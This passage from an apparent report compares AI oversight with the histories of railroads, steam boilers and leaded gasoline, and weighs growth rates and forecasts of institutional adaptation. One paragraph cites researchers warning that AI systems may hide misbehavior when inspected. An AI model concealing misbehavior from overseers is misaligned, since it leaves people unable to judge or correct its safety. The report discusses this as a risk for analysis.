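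The selection of cases can also be biased toward failures, because disasters attract historians too. The European Environment Agency, for example, chose asbestos for its study because the warnings had gone unheeded. This report includes boilers, lead and asbestos because they are informative. They are not a random sample, so any percentage calculated from them would mean little.

The choice of end date matters almost as much. Each end date below is reasonable for some purpose, but a history that stops at a moment of success makes success look like the natural outcome. A history of auditing that stopped in 1937 would describe a successful reform, while one that stopped in 2001 would end with Enron. A history of leaded gasoline that stopped in 1926 might praise the government for investigating a scare and settling it. Beniger's account reaches a mature system by about 1920, eighteen years before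 the McKesson and Robbins fraud.

### Did control arise because it was needed?

A deeper objection to drawing a forecast from Beniger is that needing new means of control does not guarantee getting them. He shows that industry needed them and that they then appeared, but this does not show that the need produced them. Many needs go unmet, as brakemen's need for safer couplers did in 1875.

The same objection applies to Chandler's work. John reports that Chandler attributed new forms of organization to the "technological imperatives" of mass production and distribution. Chandler called the rise of giant companies a "rational economic response" to railroads and telegraphs, and considered their triumph largely inevitable, even in countries that resisted it more than the United States did. The historian Charles Maier, whom John quotes, doubted that organization was the critical factor and suggested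 that the state, the workforce or individual entrepreneurs might have mattered as much.

Chandler had a good answer to part of this. Large managerial companies took over oil refining and steel but not textiles or shoes, where the technology offered less reward for central coordination. This pattern would be hard to explain if the need for coordination had made no difference. Beniger's defenders can also point to a mechanism by which that need leads to better management. Shalizi's review summarizes Beniger's argument as saying that machine industry "simply cannot work" unless somebody manages it. A railroad that could not coordinate its trains would lose customers until its managers learned how or its owners replaced them.

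That mechanism works only for failures that stop the business. A railroad that killed its brakemen could still pay dividends, and leaded gasoline sold well. Beniger's history is therefore fairly good evidence that AI companies will keep their own systems running, but much weaker evidence that they will prevent harm to others.

Even in companies, the need for control was probably not the only reason new methods of control developed. Shalizi praised Beniger's book highly but thought it strange that Beniger said so little about the military, which depends on command and control. McCallum refined his use of the telegraph on the Union's military railroads, and an Army captain was among the first advocates of systematic management. Some methods may therefore have reached industry because the Army had already paid to develop them.

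### Comparing growth rates

AI is also growing much faster than railroads did. The table's growth rates come from figures given earlier, except the steamboat rates, which come from Langlois and colleagues.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers, United States | 1900–1930 | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Railroad track, United States | 1850–1890 | 7.6% | 9.5 years |
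| Steamboat travel, western rivers | 1825–1850 | 15% | 5 years |
| Papers submitted to arXiv | 2024–2026 | 41% | 2 years |
| Pull requests at the customer-support company | Early 2025 to April 2026 | About 160% | 9 months |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 2024 to May 2026 | About 190% | 8 months |

By these figures, code at Anthropic grew about 25 times as fast as American railroad track. But track and code are too different to conclude that the need for oversight also grew 25 times as fast. Trains ran more often on each mile of track, so the need for railroad oversight grew faster than the track did, while lines of code probably exaggerate the growth in the need for oversight. The railroad figure also covers a whole country over forty years, while the code figure covers one leading company over about two. Growth of 190 percent a year cannot last for decades, because it would multiply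 the amount of code by about 40,000 in ten years.

A comparison with the growth of oversight capacity is more useful. If that capacity had grown as fast as the clerical workforce, and the need for it as fast as the track, the share of necessary checking that got done would have halved in about 34 years. This estimate is rough, because clerks did much besides checking and their numbers grew mostly after the track was in place. At the customer-support company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled in little more than a year. Nineteenth-century employers could close much of their gap by hiring, but an AI company cannot unless each person it hires can check far more than before.

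Delays that were tolerable for railroads would also be much worse for AI. Railroads took about nine years to equip their freight cars after most people agreed on the need, and at its average growth rate the network would roughly double in that time. If AI work doubled every eight months, a remedy would have to reach general use within eight months to keep pace as well as the railroads did.

Remedies for software can spread much faster than couplers did, though. Workers had to fit couplers to more than a million railroad cars, one at a time. A software company can apply an automated check to all its code at once, and the customer-support company extended automated review to most of its changes in roughly a year. The objection that AI develops too fast for oversight is therefore stronger against remedies that depend on legislation, training or experience than against those that companies can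 install.

### Other differences between AI and earlier technologies

A standard coupler could protect workers across the country because every freight car needed to do the same thing. AI models write software, screen job applicants and conduct research, so no single device or test will cover every use. Steam also had many uses, and governments dealt with them one at a time. The 1852 law covered passenger steamboats but not locomotives or factory boilers. The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI take a similar approach. But thousands of companies may rely on the same AI model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them on the same day. The developer may also be able to correct the flaw for all of them at once, which no boilermaker could do because each boiler was a separate object.

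Modern AI is also harder to understand than most earlier machines. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and Shalizi, who reviewed Beniger, explain that the mathematics of a language model is well understood, but the patterns it forms internally may not correspond to any human concept. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that such models trade worse performance in rare situations for better performance in common ones, and may give no sign when they meet something unfamiliar.

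Inspectors in 1852 did not fully understand boilers, but their pressure test worked because a boiler that holds 150 pounds of pressure can be expected to hold 100. AI is not fully understood either, and it has no equally dependable scale from easy to hard. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, does well at most tasks but failed at choosing between research proposals. Passing a demanding test in one area is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can do an apparently easier task in another.

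A boiler also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems may try to hide misbehavior, which could make it hard to assess whether safety is improving.

Finally, most of the recoveries followed a disaster, such as the collisions at Chester and Revere or the explosion near Cincinnati. Learning this way requires early disasters to be small enough for society to recover and do better. Chan and colleagues list weapons of mass destruction among the capabilities that automated research could bring sooner. If an AI system helped someone start a severe pandemic, better rules the following year would come too late for most of the people they were meant to protect. The historical record also cannot show that such an event is unlikely, because we could study that record only if no earlier technology had destroyed civilization.

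Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. In *AI Needs You*, which Chesterman reviews, Verity Harding offers the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a model for AI. The example is encouraging, but only a few governments could reach space then, and they had strategic reasons to limit what rivals did there. Chesterman thinks Harding exaggerates when she calls AI a similarly blank sheet for global rules.

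### Will there be enough time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people and organizations will mostly remain in control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. Beniger described something similar in the expansion of information work after 1880.

Their argument depends on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates this with lawyers. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Each step takes time, because companies have to build products, reorganize work and comply with regulations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's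 transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and judges that preparation for catastrophic risks is on track, with work still to do.

Some evidence supports a forecast based on these histories. Countries have taken about 45 years on average to adopt a new technology, and AI has so far increased programmers' activity much more than their releases. But an AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, as Anthropic does with Claude, without waiting for other businesses such as law firms to adopt it. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that AI already generated half of Google's new code. Misusing a model also does not require reorganizing an office first.

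In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow diffusion supports their view of the labor market, while their view of misuse rests on resilience, meaning defenses spread across society. They warn that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience may later need more burdensome and less effective measures. So even their more reassuring forecast depends on people using the time well. Railroads had twenty years between the patent for an automatic coupler and the law requiring one, and the lead industry had half a century.

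In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labor market in 2035, but objects that a change can be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Although this objection is logically sound, it does not show that AI differs in kind. Showing that would take evidence such as growth rates and failed tests.

Farrell and Shalizi place AI in what they call the Long Industrial Revolution, as a new way of organizing people and information, comparable to markets or bureaucracies. They decline to make predictions, and their historical examples give little reassurance that oversight will catch up. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let buyers trade grain without inspecting it. The owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and keep the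 difference. Farmers believed they were losing money but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical and neutral. If AI systems harm people in equally obscure ways, the harm could take a long time to recognize, even though AI is already widely discussed.

Critics of this view can reply that a bureaucracy consists of people, some of whom will notice a strange case, object to an order or talk to a reporter. Farrell and Shalizi themselves argue that officials can learn from an unusual case, while an algorithm may simply apply its existing categories. As companies hand whole tasks to agents, fewer people are in a position to notice such cases. In OpenAI's research organization, agents already do more work than people. Earlier stages of industrialization replaced a great deal of labor, but people still made most of the judgments.

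Chan and colleagues are less confident that institutions will adapt in time. Societies already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and they won't necessarily speed up because AI does. Workers may lose jobs faster than they can retrain. Governments that rush may write rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

European regulators gained power over AI developers far sooner than American ones gained power over railroad rates, which is the best evidence against this pessimism. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid progress could push governments into reform, and that AI could help them forecast what is coming. But European legislators postponed the rules for many high-risk systems by sixteen months. If the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merges kept growing at the rate of the past two years, it would quadruple in that time.
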